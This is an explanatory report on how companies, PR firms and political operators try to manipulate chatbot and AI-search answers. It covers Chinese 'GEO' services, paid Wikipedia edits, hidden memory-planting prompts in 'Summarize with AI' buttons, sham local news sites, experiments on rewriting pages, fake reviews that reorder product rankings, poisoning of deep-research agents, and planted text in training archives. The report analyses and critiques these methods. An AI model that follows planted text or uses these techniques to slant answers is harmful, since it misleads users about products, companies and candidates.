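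The China Advertising Association and the social media platform Xiaohongshu were among the first to respond to the broadcast and began work on standards and enforcement, according to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI-Generated Misinformation and Content Manipulation Spark Regulatory Crackdown in China* (2026). A state research academy had already discussed forged sources with more than 20 institutions early in the year, and participants proposed rating GEO firms for credibility. GALA expects stricter enforcement. About ten years ago, the same programme exposed abuses in targeted advertising, and several enforcement campaigns and a substantial revision of the Advertising Law followed. After the Apollo-9 broadcast, Caixin Global reported the view of Zhao Binghao, a professor, that Chinese law had not settled how to define GEO abuse, who is liable for it or what the penalties are.

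The Chinese government has political reasons to publicise "AI poisoning" too. China Media Project notes that four days before the gala, a senior member of the country's political advisory body warned in the *People's Daily* about poisoned models and "value infiltration", a phrase associated with fears of Western influence. In December the Ministry of State Security had warned about AI models biased towards Western perspectives. The harm to shoppers is real, but it also helps justify controls that go well beyond shopping. A vice-president of a Chinese commerce association has proposed a "white list" of trusted sources, which in China could keep criticism of the government, as well as fake wristbands, out of chatbot answers.

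### What GEO firms charge and promise

In China, a GEO service can cost less than a modest newspaper advertisement. Lv's *China's Annual CCTV Consumer Rights Show Uncovers AI Ad Tricks* describes a firm that charged by the keyword and promised clients a place in several chatbots' recommendations within seven working days of signing. Other firms sell subscriptions, and websites sell space for single articles.

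| What the client buys | Price | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| One keyword for three months | 3,600 yuan ($522) | Lv |
| A three-month subscription from a shopping site | 3,600 to 32,800 yuan | China Media Project |
| A year's contract promising a top-three place | 6,600 yuan | aritang |
| Work for a listed company on investors' questions | About 50,000 yuan a quarter | Caixin Global |
| One article posted on a website | A few dozen yuan | Huanqiu |

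Firms' promises are not evidence of results. One provider, surnamed Wang, told CCTV's undercover reporter that he had served more than 200 clients in a year and could put any of them in the top three on any platform. If four of his clients sold the same kind of product, he couldn't keep that promise to all of them. Wang also said he has to keep feeding the chatbots new articles because their algorithms change every week. That may be true, but it also gives him a reason to charge by the quarter.

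The trade now extends well beyond product reviews to a service for listed companies. Before a company releases its earnings, its managers meet with PR advisers and a GEO vendor, according to an industry executive cited by Caixin Global. The vendor records how chatbots currently answer questions that investors are likely to ask, writes material that supports the company's preferred account, and places it on platforms that the chatbots use. Vendors guarantee that 80% to 90% of investors who ask about the earnings will see the company's version. That guarantee is hard to believe, because vendors can test chatbots with their own questions but can't see what investors ask or what answers they get.

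According to press reports, real products have benefited too. The Straits Times relays a Chinese report about a boiler manufacturer in Qingdao that bought a six-month package from a GEO firm. The firm had AI write articles around the chosen keywords and posted them through thousands of accounts. During those six months, the manufacturer ranked first when users asked several assistants to recommend boiler brands. Promoting a boiler brand this way is harder than promoting an invented wristband, because established boiler makers already had text online. The evidence would be stronger with a record of where the company ranked before it paid.

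Some providers also offer to damage a client's competitors. Li, who runs the Liqing program through his company, Lisi Culture Media, told the CCTV reporter that a business unable to improve its own position could "poison" a rival's instead. When the reporter asked whether he meant smearing, Li said yes, and that it could be done. He gave the example of phone makers, who compete for the five or ten places in a chatbot's list. He said a brand that spends hundreds of millions of yuan a year on advertising could easily spare a few million for this. Caixin Global reports that companies use the financial version of the service to bury bad coverage of themselves and to plant damaging material about others.

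The only evidence that smearing works is sellers' claims about what they can do. CCTV did not test it, and the Apollo-9 result is weak evidence either way, because a chatbot can find thousands of existing reviews of a well-known phone brand. A smear would probably work best as an answer to a narrow question that nobody had asked before, such as whether one model's battery leaks a particular chemical. Small firms with few reviews would also be easier targets than famous ones.

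Estimates of the trade's size are too far apart to be much use. The Chinese research firm iiMedia valued it at $11.3 billion worldwide in 2025, including $5.1 billion in China, and forecast $266.3 billion worldwide by 2030. Caixin Global cites a forecast by Global Info Research of $7.3 billion by 2031. That is less than iiMedia's figure for 2025, so the two firms must be counting different things.

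### Why self-published rankings can work

American marketing firms sell a milder version of the same service. They advise clients to predict customers' questions, answer them directly and label each part of a page so that software can read it. First Page Sage, which has some 70 pages ranking itself first, goes further. Its chief executive, Evan Bailyn, told Kapelke that AI platforms treat such a ranking as reliable if it uses good criteria and "seems a little scientific". He said a company can secure a top place by reaching the first five Google results and appearing in two or three lists, especially lists worded with "top" or "best".

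Bailyn benefits if the method is well regarded, but his explanation fits what is known about retrieval. If someone asks for the best marketing agency for cybersecurity companies, a page called "The best cybersecurity marketing agencies" matches the question almost word for word and already has the form of an answer. Independent reviewers rarely cover such a narrow trade, so most competing pages are probably other agencies' rankings of themselves.

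Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, tested how little evidence such a ranking needs for AI systems to repeat it. He published an article on his own website ranking the best hot-dog eaters among technology journalists, based it on an invented contest in South Dakota and put himself first. Within 24 hours Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking, as he recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. During that interview, host Kendra Pierre-Louis searched Google for another ranking he had invented, of traffic police by their hula-hoop skills. Google's AI summary named two officers who do not exist.

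Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider then tried to take Germain's title by writing about a later contest in Paris, but the AI tool kept naming Germain as champion. He thinks this was mainly because his claim by then appeared on his own site, in his BBC article and in several blog posts. The BBC article said the claim was untrue, yet it may have helped the claim rank. Exposure seems to have had the opposite effect on the Apollo-9, since coverage led most chatbots to drop it.

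Notopoulos's failed attempt is useful partly because such failures rarely become news. CCTV probably would not have broadcast a demonstration in which no chatbot mentioned the wristband. The successes that reach the public also tend to involve invented subjects, which are the easiest case because no other text contradicts the planted claim. Once even a few pages supported Germain, a single new article could not displace him. A campaign to change what chatbots say about a famous company would face far more existing text, and controlled experiments on page changes are a better guide to its chances than stunts.

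Germain also found higher-stakes cases. In one, an AI tool's summary of reviews for a medical product drew on a fake study that a company had put online. In others, financial advice came from sponsored articles. He also mentioned a study in which ChatGPT cited a company's ranking of itself in "something like 44 percent" of searches for the best product of some kind. The figure is only a rough indication, because he was speaking from memory and did not name the study.

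### The case for correcting a description

A person or company can have a good reason to hire one of these firms. During the 2025 race for governor of New Jersey, a campaign practitioner asked Google's AI what the Republican candidate, Jack Ciattarelli, would do about healthcare. The answer cited none of his own pages. According to Campaigns & Elections' *The ‘Do My Own Research’ Voter Has a New Research Assistant*, its sources included the New Jersey AFL-CIO, a federation of trade unions, and Planned Parenthood, which provides reproductive healthcare. Both had endorsed his Democratic opponent, Mikie Sherrill.

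Supporters of Ciattarelli's opponents may have described his record accurately, and their criticism belongs in a full answer. But a voter who gets only their version misses what he promises, and his own website is the obvious place to find that. The site had the information. According to the column, the answer left it out because the text was buried deep in the site and lacked the labels and question-and-answer layout that help a search tool. If his staff had moved the text and added headings, they would have improved the answer without deceiving anyone.

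The column's method is somewhat doubtful, though. It scored each campaign's website on how well AI systems could use it, giving Ciattarelli's 74 and Sherrill's 66. Yet about half of the citations in Google's AI answers about Sherrill were to sources she controlled, largely because her official congressional site and YouTube channel supplied up-to-date statements. So a campaign that paid to raise its score might have gained very little.

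Companies have a similar reason to act when a description is out of date, and they can also ask news outlets to update old stories. But a company that pays for fake reviews is buying the kind of service Li sells, even if its reforms are real.

### Paid edits to Wikipedia

PR teams also study which sources chatbots use. Muck Rack, which sells software to such teams, found that chatbots' answers to questions about particular industries cite Wikipedia more than any other source, according to Axios. A client's Wikipedia page can therefore influence what people learn from chatbots, even if they never open the page. ChatGPT also relies heavily on news from outlets such as Reuters, while Gemini also uses sources such as Quora and YouTube.

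The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reported in January that Portland Communications, a London PR firm, had paid a middleman to edit Wikipedia pages for its clients. Portland's earlier edits had brought it bad publicity, and using a middleman kept its name off the new ones. Some of the edits obscured mentions of a major terrorist-financing case involving Qatari businessmen. The Bureau's *To put it simply, it’s hard to publish misinformation on Wikipedia* identifies the clients as the state of Qatar, a factional Libyan government and a failing billion-dollar philanthropy project. Undisclosed paid editing breaks both Wikipedia's terms and the PR profession's code of conduct. The story depends on anonymous insiders, and neither Portland nor Qatar responded to the reporters.

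Small edits last longer on Wikipedia than large ones because other editors are less likely to notice them. In Citizen Lab's *London PR Firm Rewrites Wikipedia for Governments and Billionaires* (2026), the researcher Alberto Fittarelli adds that being hard to notice also helps such edits make a narrative credible, and that the narrative is very hard to retract once it has spread. Deletions are especially hard to detect in a chatbot's answer. If an answer about a businessman leaves out a court case, every sentence may still be true, and its link leads to a source that most people trust.

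Millions of people read Wikipedia, so Portland's clients had reason to pay for the edits even if they weren't thinking about chatbots. Any influence on AI systems may have been a side effect.

### Instructions planted in an assistant's memory

Microsoft found 31 companies that targeted AI systems directly, using hidden prompts in "Summarize with AI" buttons. The companies came from more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and law, and one sold security products. The most aggressive prompts inserted whole passages of sales copy, listing a product's features as if the user wanted the assistant to remember them.

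A company needs no special skill to do this. Microsoft traced the practice to publicly available tools, including a package of ready-made code called CiteMET and plugins that add the buttons to a website. Their promoters call the method an "SEO growth hack for LLMs", which may explain why ordinary businesses adopted it apparently without seeing it as an attack.

The instruction can also help people whom the company never meant to help. An assistant that has stored a health website as an authority may treat everything on the site as reliable, including strangers' comments. Microsoft raises this as a risk but does not report a case of it.

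Microsoft's researchers concluded that the technique is already widespread, but their count is weak evidence for this because they did not say how many links they had examined or how many people had clicked on them. Microsoft also sells email security software that can search for such links, so it benefits if customers worry about them.

Some accounts confuse this technique with GEO. China Media Project, for instance, describes the Chinese trade as using hidden instructions. But according to CCTV, the Apollo-9 articles were ordinary promotional text that a search tool found, and the insider never touched any user's stored memory. The difference matters because a user can delete a stored instruction but not an article on the web.

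### Political sites that pose as local news

Political advocates in the United States are openly adapting to chatbots. Campaigns now write for them too, replacing brief policy statements with much more detailed ones and adding pages of questions and answers, according to WTOP's *How AI is starting to influence political campaigns* (2026). A Democratic-aligned public relations firm has commissioned research on how voters use chatbots to learn about candidates, according to NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems*.

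WTOP also reports that chatbots rarely use paywalled news articles and are more likely to refer to local news than to national outlets. According to Stocktonia, the team behind CampSight, a tool that shows candidates what chatbots say about them, also found that popular chatbots often left out paywalled publications. Favorable coverage in free local news is therefore useful to a campaign, and someone appears to have started manufacturing such coverage.

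NPR's *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026) describes a group of 37 websites that VisionHeight, a digital security firm, identified before the November midterm elections. Ten pose as local news outlets, and each promotes one Democrat in a competitive House race. Ten more publish opinion articles supporting the same candidates. Five publish national round-ups with titles such as "Public Safety Democrats", and twelve cover individual states. The Kalamazoo Beacon, whose code describes it as reporting on southwest Michigan, had published 16 stories, all about the Democrat Sean McCann.

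The sites almost certainly share an operator. All 37 date from 15 September, and 36 of them were registered within eight minutes. In early October the ten supposed news outlets still had the same description, which promised community stories "once a content-sourcing workflow exists". That sounds like a planning note the operator forgot to remove.

Nobody has established who operates the sites. JoAnna Mendoza, one of the candidates they promote, and the Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee both denied being behind them. McCann and several Democratic fundraising groups did not respond to NPR. A candidate can benefit from such a site without knowing about it, so the choice of candidates doesn't identify the sponsor.

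The sites' design is good evidence that the operator had AI systems in mind. Every site explicitly allows a long list of AI companies' crawlers, which many news organisations block. Every site also has an llms.txt file, like the Hanover Institute's, that lists its articles in plain text for language models. Few websites have such a file, and those that do tend to deal with technology or business. Many of the sites' articles are written as questions and answers.

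Much of what the articles claim may be accurate, since they link to sources such as congressional voting records and mainstream news reports. However, the Kalamazoo Beacon presents advocacy as the work of a news outlet. Renée DiResta, who studies online influence campaigns at Georgetown University, told NPR that it makes sense for campaigns to optimise their message for chatbots, but that posing as a news outlet is deception.

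NPR asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Google search 37 questions about the ten House races, some about which candidates cared about an issue such as public safety and others about a particular candidate's priorities. ChatGPT cited at least one of the sites in 19 answers, often alongside better sources such as the candidates' own websites or Ballotpedia, a reference site on elections. In 17 of those answers, it cited one of the supposed local news outlets. When the reporters asked which candidates in McCann's district cared about affordability, ChatGPT put him at the top for the "most detailed published affordability plan" and linked to the Beacon.

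Gemini cited none of the sites and declined to answer seven of the questions. Google search did not show the sites on its first page of results or mention them in its AI summaries. Google's ranking may have kept the sites out of the pages available to Gemini, in which case Gemini never had to evaluate them. The planted pages reached users of ChatGPT but not users of Gemini, so a finding about ChatGPT can't be assumed to apply to other chatbots.

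The result for ChatGPT is also imprecise, because NPR asked each question once and a chatbot can cite different pages when someone repeats a question. The reporters chose races that the sites covered, so the figure of about half does not apply to political questions generally. A citation also does not prove that the site changed the answer, since ChatGPT might have praised McCann's plan after reading only his campaign website. The investigation covered one network and does not show whether supporters of Republicans run similar sites.

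ChatGPT relied on the network even more for smaller races. One of the state sites, the Wolverine State Report, had covered five candidates for city councils in Michigan. When NPR asked ChatGPT about each candidate's positions, it cited the site all five times. Reporters seldom cover such candidates, so a voter checking the answer might have found little else to read.

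## Experiments on whether planted pages change AI search answers

NPR's reporters could see that ChatGPT cited sham local news sites, but not what it would have answered without those sites. Researchers can make that comparison by asking the same question before and after altering a page. Their experiments show that rewriting a page can greatly increase how much of an answer draws on it, if the search tool has already found the page. There is weaker evidence that rewriting helps a page get found, and almost none that it changes a model's judgement of a well-known subject.

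A planted page can succeed in different ways. If a user asks which clothing manufacturers have stopped using forced labour, the answer might cite one manufacturer's page, list that manufacturer above its competitors, or conclude that the company has reformed instead of calling the evidence unclear. A citation doesn't imply a better ranking or a more favourable verdict. The experiments mostly measured citations and rankings.

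### Measuring a page's share of an answer

Later experiments followed the design that Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues used in *GEO*. For each question, they took the top five Google results and had GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, write an answer that cited them. They then picked one of the five pages at random, had a language model rewrite it in one of nine ways, and generated the answer again.

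To compare the two answers, they needed a number for how much of an answer came from a given page. They counted words, but gave less weight to later sentences, which readers are less likely to reach:

visibility of a page = sum over the sentences that cite it of (words in the sentence × e^(−p/N)) / words in the whole answer

Here p is the sentence's place in the answer and N is the number of sentences. If a sentence cites several pages, each page gets an equal share of its words. A final step scales the scores so that they add up to 100% for each answer.

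Suppose an answer about the manufacturer has four sentences of 20 words each. The first cites the manufacturer's own page, the next two cite a newspaper, and the last cites a trade union. The manufacturer's page scores 20 × e^(−1/4) / 80, or about 0.195. The newspaper scores about 0.270 and the union about 0.092. Scaled to total 100%, the manufacturer has 35% of the answer, the newspaper 48% and the union 17%. The manufacturer gets about twice the union's share for the same number of words because its sentence comes first. The score measures prominence, not approval, so the manufacturer would still get 35% if those 20 words dismissed its claims as unproven.

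With five pages competing, the average page began with a share of 19.3%. Adding quotations raised this to 27.2%, the largest gain of the nine changes tested. Marketers' claim that GEO raises visibility "by 40%" comes from this increase of 7.9 percentage points, which is 41% of the starting share. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a critical survey of the field, rejects the 40% as a general claim because it is the best result on one measure in one set-up.

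A later test by Wu and colleagues supports the survey's caution. It used the same kinds of rewriting and the same benchmark, but a newer model and different candidate pages. The table shows the change in a page's share, calculated from the scores in the two papers.

| Change to the page | Original test (GPT-3.5) | Later test (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding quotations | +41% | +19% |
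| Adding statistics | +31% | +2% |
| Making the prose more fluent | +28% | +22% |
| Citing sources | +27% | +10% |
| Using a more persuasive tone | +10% | +14% |
| Adding keywords from the question | −8% | −7% |

Adding statistics went from being the second-best method to having almost no effect. Both the model and the pages had changed, so it's impossible to tell which caused the drop. A firm that still sells this method based on the 2023 result may be selling something that no longer works.

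The original test also didn't require the additions to be true. In one example, the rewriting model inserted "a staggering 70% increase in robotic involvement" into an article on automation, and the page's visibility rose by 65.5%. Aggarwal and colleagues give no source for the 70% figure. Some of the reported gains may therefore have come from invented evidence, which an honest company correcting its record could not use.

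The researchers also tried some of the changes on Perplexity, a commercial AI search service. Quotations raised the average share from 24.1% to 29.1%, and statistics raised it to 26.2%. The pages belonged to other people, so the researchers presumably had to supply the rewritten text. The result shows that a commercial system could respond to the changes, but it doesn't show that its search would have found the altered pages on the web.

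Because the shares add up to 100%, a page can gain only if others lose. When the researchers rewrote all five pages by adding source citations, the page that Google had ranked fifth gained 115% on average and the top page lost 30%. They present this as a benefit to small businesses that can't compete with large ones in ordinary search, but a front site ranked fifth would benefit equally.

### Learning what a model prefers

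Aggarwal and colleagues had guessed which changes might work, whereas AutoGEO, the system that Wu and colleagues built, derives rules from thousands of answers. For each question, it finds the two candidate pages whose visibility in the answer differs most. A language model explains why one page was more visible and condenses the explanation into a short observation. The system merges the observations from all the questions into a list of rules and drops the vague ones. Finally, a language model rewrites the target page to follow the rules.

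For research questions, the rules favour pages that cover the whole topic and explain causes. For shopping questions, they favour step-by-step instructions and clear recommendations. Rules learned from Gemini, GPT and Claude on the same questions overlapped by 79% to 84%, but the rules for shopping overlapped with those for general questions by only 35% to 40%. This suggests that a campaign could use the same rules for several chatbots but would need different rules for different subjects.

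AutoGEO raised a page's average share much more than the older methods did. On research questions, with Gemini writing the answers, the share rose from 20.2% to 43.8%, compared with 27.8% for the best older method and about 31% for two attacks that hid instructions to the model in the page. With Claude, AutoGEO's effect was smaller, a rise from 20.2% to 30.5%. If these results hold outside the laboratory, a campaign has little reason to hide instructions, because ordinary-looking prose works better and is harder to object to.

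Wu and colleagues report that the rewriting did not harm the quality of the answers. Their results for Gemini broadly support this, but with Claude on research questions, one measure of how faithfully the answers reflected their sources fell from 96.5 to 85.0. The measures also can't show whether a source is true, so an answer that accurately repeats a false source could score well.

### How a gain disappears before the answer

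AutoGEO's pages were always among the five that the model received. *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) observes that most research in the field uses this kind of setup. The setup is a sensible way to isolate the effect of wording, but it assumes that the search tool will still find the rewritten page. Kim and colleagues tested that assumption in SAGEO Arena, their research version of an AI search engine. They chose a page that had already reached the model writing the answer, rewrote it without knowing the user's question, put it back among the 171,000 documents, and ran the search again.

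Rewriting the manufacturer's page could make it harder to retrieve. Suppose the page starts among the top ten results and has a 50% chance of being cited, the average in the experiment. AutoGEO lengthens the text and replaces "forced labour" in several places with "coercive employment practices". The user's question still contains "forced labour", so a retriever that matches words gives the page a lower score. In the experiment, the share of pages retrieved in the top 20 fell from 58% to 37% after AutoGEO rewrote their body text.

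Next, the reranker sorts the remaining passages. Every page was in its top ten before being rewritten, but only 58% were still there afterwards. The rest never reached the model that writes the answer. The share of pages cited fell from 50% to 39%.

Yet the pages that still reached the writing model were cited more often than before (39 out of 58, or 67%). A study that gave that model every page might have reported a rise from 50% to about 67%, even though the citation rate across the whole process fell to 39%. The comparison is rough because the pages that survived the earlier stages may have been better to begin with.

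The experiment may also exaggerate the damage. Kim and colleagues selected only pages that were already in the top ten, so any change to a page could lower that proportion but not raise it. The loss at retrieval also depended heavily on the retriever. When they used one that compares meanings instead of words, the proportion of AutoGEO pages in the top 20 fell only from 68% to 66%. Outsiders don't know which retrieval methods commercial engines combine, so they can't tell which figure is closer to what a real campaign would face.

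Changing only a page's title, summary, headings and machine-readable labels had nearly the opposite effect. On average across ten methods, it raised the share of pages in the top 20 from 58% to 71%, but raised citations only from 50% to 52%. Most citations came from the body text, which these changes did not alter. Kim and colleagues then designed a method that treated each stage separately, which raised citations to 58%. This result is probably a better guide to what skilled rewriting can achieve than AutoGEO's doubling, although it too comes from a research system.

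Their case studies also suggest that pages do better when the answer comes early and worse when a rewrite moves it further down. The Hanover Institute's question-and-answer reports use the format this result favours. But *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* expresses little confidence that any honest form of GEO makes pages easier to find on several engines for long.

### Moving a product up a list

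Companies often care more about their place in a chatbot's recommendations than about being cited. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization*, tested whether text in a product listing could change that place. They collected the top ten Amazon search results for each of 200 products in 15 categories. They had a model rank ten listings at a time, then tried to promote the product that came last.

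Without any change, the last product never reached the top five. The models largely kept the order of the search results, so ordinary search ranking can decide much of what a chatbot recommends before the chatbot has compared anything.

The researchers then added text to the last listing, asked the model to rank the products again, and had a language model revise the text until the ranking was close to their target. With the most effective kind of text, the product reached first place in 80.3% of trials and the top five in 91.4%. These figures are averages over GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Grok 3, all models from 2024 or 2025.

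Reasoned comparisons of the products and fake customer reviews both worked well. A string of mostly meaningless characters, tuned on a smaller model, put its product first in roughly a third of trials, but a simple check for garbled text would catch it. The fake reviews, which described purchases nobody had made, would be much harder to spot because they were nearly as fluent as ordinary listings.

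Jin and colleagues used the companies' live models but not live search. They could show a model the same ten listings repeatedly while they adjusted the text, whereas a real seller doesn't know which nine competitors a customer's search will return or in what order. They also altered only one listing at a time. If all ten sellers altered theirs, only one could rank first. The 80% figure therefore shows that a model's ranking is easy to change under favourable conditions, and a seller should expect a considerably lower figure.

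### A sentence in a discussion thread

Deep-research agents are AI systems that run many searches on one question and write a long report with citations. Nobody planting text can predict an agent's exact searches, but *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) found that searches on related questions keep returning the same few pages, many of which anyone can edit or comment on. Posts and videos from sites such as Reddit and YouTube made up 17% to 23% of the pages that three agents retrieved. One of the agents retrieved the same YouTube video for 11 different questions comparing products.

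The researchers ran 176 questions on 11 topics, including restaurants, dating apps and antivirus software, through STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, three agents whose code is public. The searches were live, but the researchers didn't post anything online. Whenever a chosen page came up, a program changed the search results before the agent saw them, adding to the page's short description about 13 words that recommended an invented product or business. If the search didn't return the page, the agent never saw the text, and in those runs no report named the invented item.

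| Agent | Runs in which the text reached the agent | Reports naming the item, when it did | Reports naming the item, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 61% | 51% | 31% |
| STORM | 76% | 49% | 37% |
| OmniThink | 57% | 38% | 22% |

The last column is the first percentage multiplied by the second. The 38% to 51% range in the paper's abstract covers only the runs in which the planted text reached the agent. The last column's range of 22% to 37% is more relevant to someone planning a campaign or worried about one, and it is still high for a single sentence on one page.

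In a harder test, the agents read entire Reddit threads, and the planted passage, now about 130 words long, made up at most 4% of what they retrieved. They still named the invented item in 30% to 53% of the runs in which they retrieved the passage. Zhang and colleagues also tried 460 questions adapted from forums about medical supplements, and one agent's reports named a non-existent compound 10% of the time. Moderators of a supplements forum had already reported real attempts of this kind after an early draft of the paper became public.

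Real attempts could be less effective than the simulated ones, because moderators delete posts and search engines take time to index new ones. They could also be more effective, because the researchers put their text at the end of each page, where agents are most likely to miss it.

The researchers did not try the attack on commercial agents, because that would have meant posting false recommendations where real people could find them. Instead, they could only count how often the agents cited user-generated pages. These pages made up 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's citations, but only three of the 748 citations from OpenAI's agent. OpenAI's agent may therefore be much less exposed to the attack, although it could also be reading such pages without citing them.

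The attack changed little else in the report. When the researchers planted an invented Mexican restaurant in Austin, it joined a list that still began with a well-known real one. The attacked reports were so similar to the originals that comparing the two did not reliably reveal the attack. Being added to a list is enough for a restaurant owner, but a government that wants a chatbot to stop saying it has committed war crimes needs to change the rest of the answer.

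### Authority, repetition and the name of the source

Planted text changes a verdict only if it both reaches the model and persuades it. Aggarwal and colleagues expected models trained to follow instructions to respond to confident, persuasive writing, but found no significant improvement. Quotations and named sources gave larger gains in their test, which suggests that apparent evidence matters more than a confident tone. The later test with Gemini weakens that conclusion, because citing sources helped slightly less than a persuasive tone.

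Planting a claim on several pages seems to work slightly better than planting it on one. When Zhang and colleagues planted text on three pages instead of one, it reached the agents more often. In the runs where it did reach them, the agents were also more likely to name the invented item in their reports. Co-STORM's rate rose from 51% to 62%, and the other two agents' rates rose by about four points each. This fits the idea that several pages making the same claim look like independent confirmation. But more planted text does not always raise the rate. When the researchers targeted a whole section of a site, such as a Reddit community, OmniThink's rate fell to 23%.

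The results also depended on the subject. When the planted text reached them, the agents named an invented roadside assistance service in 45% to 100% of reports, but an invented cryptocurrency in no more than 30%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models treat unknown cryptocurrencies with more scepticism. They didn't test this, but if they're right, a model's general knowledge can protect its answers about a subject even when nothing it retrieves contradicts the planted claim.

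None of these experiments kept the text the same and changed only the publisher's name, which is the test needed to study reputation laundering. If a model gives more weight to a passage from an "institute for ethical sourcing" than to the same passage from the manufacturer, the disguise is worth paying for because of its effect on the model. Otherwise, it mainly helps to fool people who click on the link.

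### From products to states and public figures

Results about citations probably carry over fairly well from products to politics, but results about recommendations do not. An agent can add an invented restaurant to its list because nothing else it reads contradicts the praise. A claim that a state did not commit war crimes would compete with court documents, news reports, the state's own earlier statements and what the model learned in training. The search system would have to select a passage making the claim as one of the few the model receives, and the model would then have to give it more weight than the others.

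Political subjects may not always be harder to influence, though. AutoGEO raised a page's share of the answer from 18.3% to 34.1% on shopping questions, and by more on research questions. In SAGEO Arena, shopping was the only one of nine domains in which every kind of rewriting reduced citations. Zhang and colleagues cite a finding by Mochizuki and colleagues that AI search answers to political questions take around 30% of their citations from user-generated content. Planted text could therefore appear in such answers, though nobody has shown that it changes their conclusions.

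Even a famous subject can have data voids. For example, one of Parscale's articles is about whether a US-owned nuclear facility in Israel would suit Trump's foreign policy, and there may be little independent writing on that question. A single planted page would have far more competition on a broad question, such as whether Israel is starving Gaza.

A state can also publish many pages, as the Hanover Institute did, while most of these experiments altered a single page or listing. Several reports from one campaign might fill several of the search results a model is given, or the search engine might treat them as near-copies from one site and show only the best one. The small gain from planting text on three pages does not show which is more likely.

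Testing directly whether planted pages change a model's verdict would be fairly cheap. Researchers could collect real search results about a contested charge against a country and ask a model many times for its conclusion, first with no planted pages, then with one, then with five. Raters who did not know how many planted pages were used could record whether each answer accepted, disputed or rejected the charge. A program could insert the pages into the results, as Zhang and colleagues did, so nobody would need to put false text on the web. The researchers could also attribute the planted page to a newspaper in half the trials and to the government in the rest, to measure how much the disguise adds to the page's effect.

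## Tests of whether planted text reaches and changes a model's training

In the search experiments, researchers gave a model planted text and compared its answers. Outsiders can't run the same comparison on a commercial model's training, because developers rarely disclose their training data and few people can afford to train a large model twice. Researchers have instead searched public archives for campaign text, tested whether finished models can reproduce it, and trained smaller models on text they wrote or collected. They have found planted text in a major archive, but nobody has shown that training on text from a campaign aimed at AI systems changed a commercial model's assessment of a state, company or public figure.

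Text is present if it is in an archive or training set. A model has memorised the text if it can reproduce a passage nearly word for word. The text has changed the model's assessment if, with search switched off, the model describes the actor differently than it would have without the text. A model could memorise the clothing manufacturer's press release and still answer that the company's suppliers used forced labour. It could also describe the company favourably after training on thousands of differently worded pages, without being able to reproduce any of them.

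### From a web page to a training set

A page can reach a model's training data only if a crawler copies it, an archive stores it, and it survives filtering and the removal of duplicates. The developer then trains the model and tunes it to act as an assistant, and this tuning may weaken what the model learned earlier.

Some campaigns unintentionally fail at the crawling stage because of how their websites are built. For *Pravda in the pipeline*, DFRLab, a research group at the Washington think tank the Atlantic Council, searched Common Crawl for the websites of Glassbridge, a network of Chinese PR firms that distributes Chinese state media under other names. The archive held many of the pages, but every one that DFRLab spot-checked was missing its article text. The sites load their articles with JavaScript, code that runs in a visitor's browser, and Common Crawl's crawler copies a page's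 raw code without running it.

The Pravda network's pages are easier to copy. Its English-language site allows crawlers and publishes a sitemap, which lists pages for them to visit. Ordinary websites also publish sitemaps, mainly for search engines, so the sitemap is weak evidence that the operators had AI training in mind.

The Guardian's *Fake US thinktank set up and funded by Israel* (2026) reports a similar search of Common Crawl for the Israeli campaign's sites. The table gives both sets of counts and the results of DFRLab's attempts to make Meta's Llama 3.1 model reproduce the text.

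| Text | Pages in Common Crawl | Did Llama 3.1 reproduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| The Pravda network's English-language site | 37 in November 2024, about 40,000 by November 2025 | Nearly all too recent to test |
| One RT article from January 2023 | At least 17 copies in 2023 | Yes, almost word for word |
| Reliable Russian News | Nearly 10,000 during 2023 | No |
| Glassbridge's own articles | Many pages, but no article text in those checked | No |
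| Seven Clock Tower X sites | 294 entries in the July 2026 index | Too recent to test |
| The Hanover Institute | None in the July 2026 index | Too recent to test |

These counts are tiny next to a full crawl. Common Crawl put its October 2026 crawl at 2.16 billion pages. If July's was about as large, the 294 pages from Clock Tower X's sites made up roughly one page in seven million. The Pravda site's share would be about one in 54,000 even if a single crawl contained all 40,000 of its pages. But on a question about which little has been written (a "data void"), even a few of Clock Tower X's pages could be a large part of the available text.

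The counts also exclude data that developers collect themselves, so they don't show whether OpenAI's crawler ever visited the site or copied Hanover's reports.

Common Crawl's raw pages still have to pass through filters. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched for state media websites in FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two public training sets built from filtered Common Crawl pages. They found 118 million articles from state media, a category that includes independent public broadcasters such as the BBC as well as government-controlled outlets. Filters that look for badly written or repetitive pages are unlikely to remove professionally edited articles, whoever paid for them.

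FineWeb's makers removed duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls, so an article that stays online can enter the training set repeatedly. Removing duplicates across the whole collection would have reduced the 118 million articles to 58 million.

Blocking of crawlers by news publishers also appears to be skewing training data. Among English-language state-media pages in the archives, the share from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the last jump, which began in late 2024, to publishers opting out of crawling. The number of pages from independent outlets fell several-fold, while the number from controlled outlets changed far less. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets* (2025) likewise warns that uneven blocking may skew training sets towards low-quality or polarised content.

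The 93% is a share of state-media pages, which made up only about 0.2% of all English pages in 2025. The researchers also applied 2025 labels to every year, and those labels count Voice of America and its sister stations as controlled because they were reclassified that year. With 2022 labels, the rise is still large, from 33% to 82%.

### What a completion test can show

DFRLab tested whether Llama 3.1 had memorised an article by giving the model the article's opening sentence and letting it continue. DFRLab used the "base" version, which has learned to continue text but has not yet been tuned to act as an assistant. That tuning hides much of what a model has memorised, so the test doesn't work on ChatGPT. If a base model reproduces the next several sentences word for word, it almost certainly trained on a copy of the article, because a match that long is very unlikely to happen by chance.

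The article the model completed came from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, and promoted a false Kremlin claim about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. DFRLab thinks the 17 archived copies probably explain why the model had memorised it. That is plausible, but the test shows only which words a model learned, not which page they came from. Other websites may have copied the article, and Meta could have collected it from any of them.

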